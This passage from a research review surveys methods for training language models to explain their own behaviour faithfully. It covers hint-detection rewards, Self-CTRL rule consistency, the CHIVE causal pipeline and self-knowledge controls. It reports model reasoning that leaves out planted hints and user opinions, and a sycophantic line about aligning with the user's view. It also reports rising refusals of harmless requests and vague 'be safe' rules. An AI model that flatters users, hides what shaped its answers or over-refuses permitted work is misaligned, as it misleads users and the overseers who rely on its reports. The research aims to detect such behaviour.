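The weight R depends on whether the reasoning made the simulator's predictions better or worse than those of a second simulator given only the question and answer. The second simulator is also a useful control, because if it improves too, the model's answers have become easier to predict and the reasoning may be no more informative.

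Hase and Potts scored hint detection by the geometric mean of the share of influential hints the simulator detected and the share of harmless hints it correctly did not flag. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training on sentence pairs raised the share of influential hints detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If false alarms were 3% throughout, the score would rise from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92. Across four datasets the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points, and Hase and Potts give 35 as their headline figure.

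One example concerns a woman who ate the doughnut her husband was saving. The user asks whether this was such a big deal and adds, "I think the answer is no." The model answers no, but without the user's opinion it would answer yes. After training, its reasoning first argues for yes and then states, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Hase and Potts say the reasoning before training doesn't mention the user's opinion, but it did note the opinion before giving another reason for the answer. It would therefore have passed a test that looks only for mentions. The simulator-based reward is stricter because the reasoning must show that the opinion made a difference.

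On general questions, the gain was only about 2 points. For this test, a language model wrote related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or replacing one kind of mixture with another. Hase and Potts kept only the questions where the simulator's own answer differed from the trained model's, so the simulator needed the reasoning to predict correctly. The benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on sentence pairs and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On two other datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers.

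Scoring explains part of the gap between 35 and 2. A model that almost never acknowledges hints starts with a very low score, whereas about 75% of the reasoning on general questions already led to a correct prediction. But planted hints are also an easier target, because the model can learn to look for one kind of sentence. In support of this, training barely helped when a fake comment marked an option as incorrect (53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option). Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted hints and general questions.

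### Rules that match behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards general rules instead of explanations of single answers. The model states how it handles a class of requests and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request from that class. The reward is higher when the rule and the response agree. Training can change the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

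Their most exact experiment uses 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. They trained a model to produce flips for each coin. For 50 coins, they also taught it to state the probability of heads. For another 40, the model then stated a probability and was rewarded according to how likely that probability made its own flips. If it produced 7 heads in 10 flips, stating 0.7 would give a log-likelihood of 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.1, and stating 0.5 would give −6.9.

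The last ten coins, which had no reward, were used to test whether this ability extended to them. On these coins, agreement between stated and actual rates, measured by R² (1 is perfect), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that directly learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62, so the model's own flips were about as useful as the correct values.

The other experiment concerns refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. Several copies of the model, told to judge from conflicting ethical outlooks, score whether a response follows the stated rule. After Pres and colleagues trained only the explanations, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse if it followed its new rules. The model refused 92% of them, compared with 36% before training. When the researchers trained only the behaviour, the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%.

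Training the behaviour raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues do not consider this increase substantial, though users would probably notice it. A predictor also still did worse with the rules than without them (a normalized simulatability gain of −0.29), whereas explanation training raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81.

A model's behavior can also agree with its stated rules when those rules are useless. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often gave the rule "be safe" for every situation. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to name what the model would and would not write, and penalized needless refusals. Using judges with conflicting outlooks also helps, because they are likely to disagree about whether a response follows a vague rule. These measures work only if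 there are examples on both sides of the boundary a rule describes. Qwen3 8B complied with so many requests that there was little data to test its rules about refusing.

### Learning the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran interventions on a fixed model, described each result in a sentence, and trained a copy of the model to produce that sentence. The training was supervised and used no reward. In one task, they removed a line such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. In another, they swapped internal states between two inputs, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the output would change and what it would become.

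The table shows how often the whole prediction about Qwen3 8B was correct.

| Explainer | Hint removed | State swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage as privileged access, meaning a model can use information about itself that an outside model lacks. They found a similar advantage in a third task, describing which inputs activate an internal feature. A trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 on its own features, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 on the same features. But the 70B model's score rose to 74 when the researchers started from a layer already trained to convert the 8B model's states into the 70B model's format. On this task, much of the 8B model's advantage seems to come from being able to read the format of its own states.

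### Causes that nobody planted

The experiments on hints all tell the model where to look. Karvonen and colleagues wanted causes that no experimenter had chosen, and built the agent that traced Gemma's coding error to the names of two parameters. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

- Sample: the explained model responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
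- Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes/no question that identifies each one.
- Investigate: an agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses per edit. Another model answers the yes/no question for each response.
- Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In the coding example, the function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed a range of 2 to 9. Besides the neutral names, other edits helped narrow down the cause.

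| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original ("max" and "min") | 87% |
| Parameters named "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters named "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters named "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Original function without the surrounding program | 93% |
| Original with a comment explaining the parameters | 73% |

The errors became more common as the names suggested limits more strongly, while the surrounding program made little difference, and showing both results required more than one edit.

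Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. Without this gap, chance would decide many labels, because with 30 responses per version the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are plausible, since each describes an edit that the agent chose to try.

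Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated how likely each claim about Gemma was to be true. The score is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.814 from the conversation alone. With tools that read Gemma's activations, it scored 0.810 using a model that answers questions about activations, 0.808 using a natural language autoencoder and 0.812 using a sparse autoencoder. The tools did not improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

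The tools did influence the predictions. The natural language autoencoder made Claude predict no effect more often, which lowered Claude's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" because that name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

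These results apply only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result Claude is supposed to predict.

They also trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B, to answer yes or no to roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behaviour. Both improved on new conversations and on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On both sets, they came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score, which it achieved without such training.

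Both models also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Before training, when users stated an opinion, the 8B model always said that removing it would change its response. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The 397B model detected only 11% of the influential opinions after training, up from none, but had no false alarms. This transfer is still much wider than what Cheah and colleagues or Hase and Potts found.

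The results were mixed when the models had to explain a behaviour without being offered a possible cause, which is much harder than answering a yes/no question that names one. Training made the 397B model better at citing hints that had mattered and leaving out those that had not (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the 8B model did not improve. The 8B model cited users' opinions in 84% of the cases where they had mattered and in 82% of those where they had not. On unplanted behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. The untrained models' explanations made no difference to the simulators.

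### Knowledge of oneself or of models in general

A model trained in these ways may be reporting the causes of its own answers. It may instead have learned which changes usually matter, for example that a teacher's opinion tends to sway an answer to a hard question. Both would earn much the same reward, but explanations based on general knowledge fail when a model is unusual, which is when people most need an explanation.

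One control is to train a different model on the same data to explain the first model's behaviour. Li and colleagues found that Qwen explained itself much better than Llama explained it, which is evidence for self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same two models on CHIVE's claims and found that neither had an advantage in explaining itself. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models need more training data before it appears on such varied behaviour.

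A difference between the tasks may also contribute. A copy of Qwen can predict what happens when "Hint: A" is removed by answering the question again without the hint, and it will do this more accurately than Llama. The copy is using real information about itself, but it gets that information by repeating a short calculation. This method is much harder to use for predicting how a long response would change after an edit described in a sentence. Claude, an outside model with no training on the task, predicted the two trained models' behaviour about as well as they did, which is consistent with this explanation.

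Another control uses out-of-date training labels. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict the effect of removing a hint, using labels from before training. A penalty kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, but some changed anyway. In those cases, a model that had learned only the pattern in the labels should describe its old behaviour. Qwen's explanations instead matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

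To test whether the new behaviour had only become easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the changed model. They also trained Qwen entirely on labels from Llama, which matched Qwen's labels on only 53% of the examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour (69%) better than they matched Llama's. These results are hard to explain if the model learned only which hints usually matter.

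A third approach is to use tasks where general knowledge can't help the model. The names of the imaginary coins give no clue to their probabilities, so the improvement on the ten untouched coins must come from what the model learned about its own flips. Guo and colleagues similarly trained Qwen to answer multiple-choice questions about invented, alien-sounding subjects, but not to explain its answers. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time. A version that had learned to explain its answers to ordinary questions, but had never seen the invented ones, did no better than chance at predicting the first version's behaviour.

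Guo and colleagues also swapped internal states between questions. Swaps that changed Qwen's answer tended to change its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is inevitable because the request for an explanation contains the original question, but the closer link seems to accompany explanations that follow current behaviour.

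These controls provide good evidence of self-knowledge when the question names one hint and the answer is short. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on only one such task, and they do not fully explain when the effect appears. They propose that the labels must agree with the model's current behaviour at least about 70% of the time, but their experiments with different learning rates produced evidence against this. For the unplanted behaviours in CHIVE, general prediction is the simpler explanation so far.

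Neither Cheah and colleagues nor Hase and Potts compared their trained models with an outside model trained on the same data. A direct test of the insertion reward would use some words that change Llama's answer but not Qwen's, and others that change Qwen's but not Llama's. A model that learned only which words usually matter would mention both kinds about equally often, while a model that reported the causes of its own answers would mention only the words that changed them.
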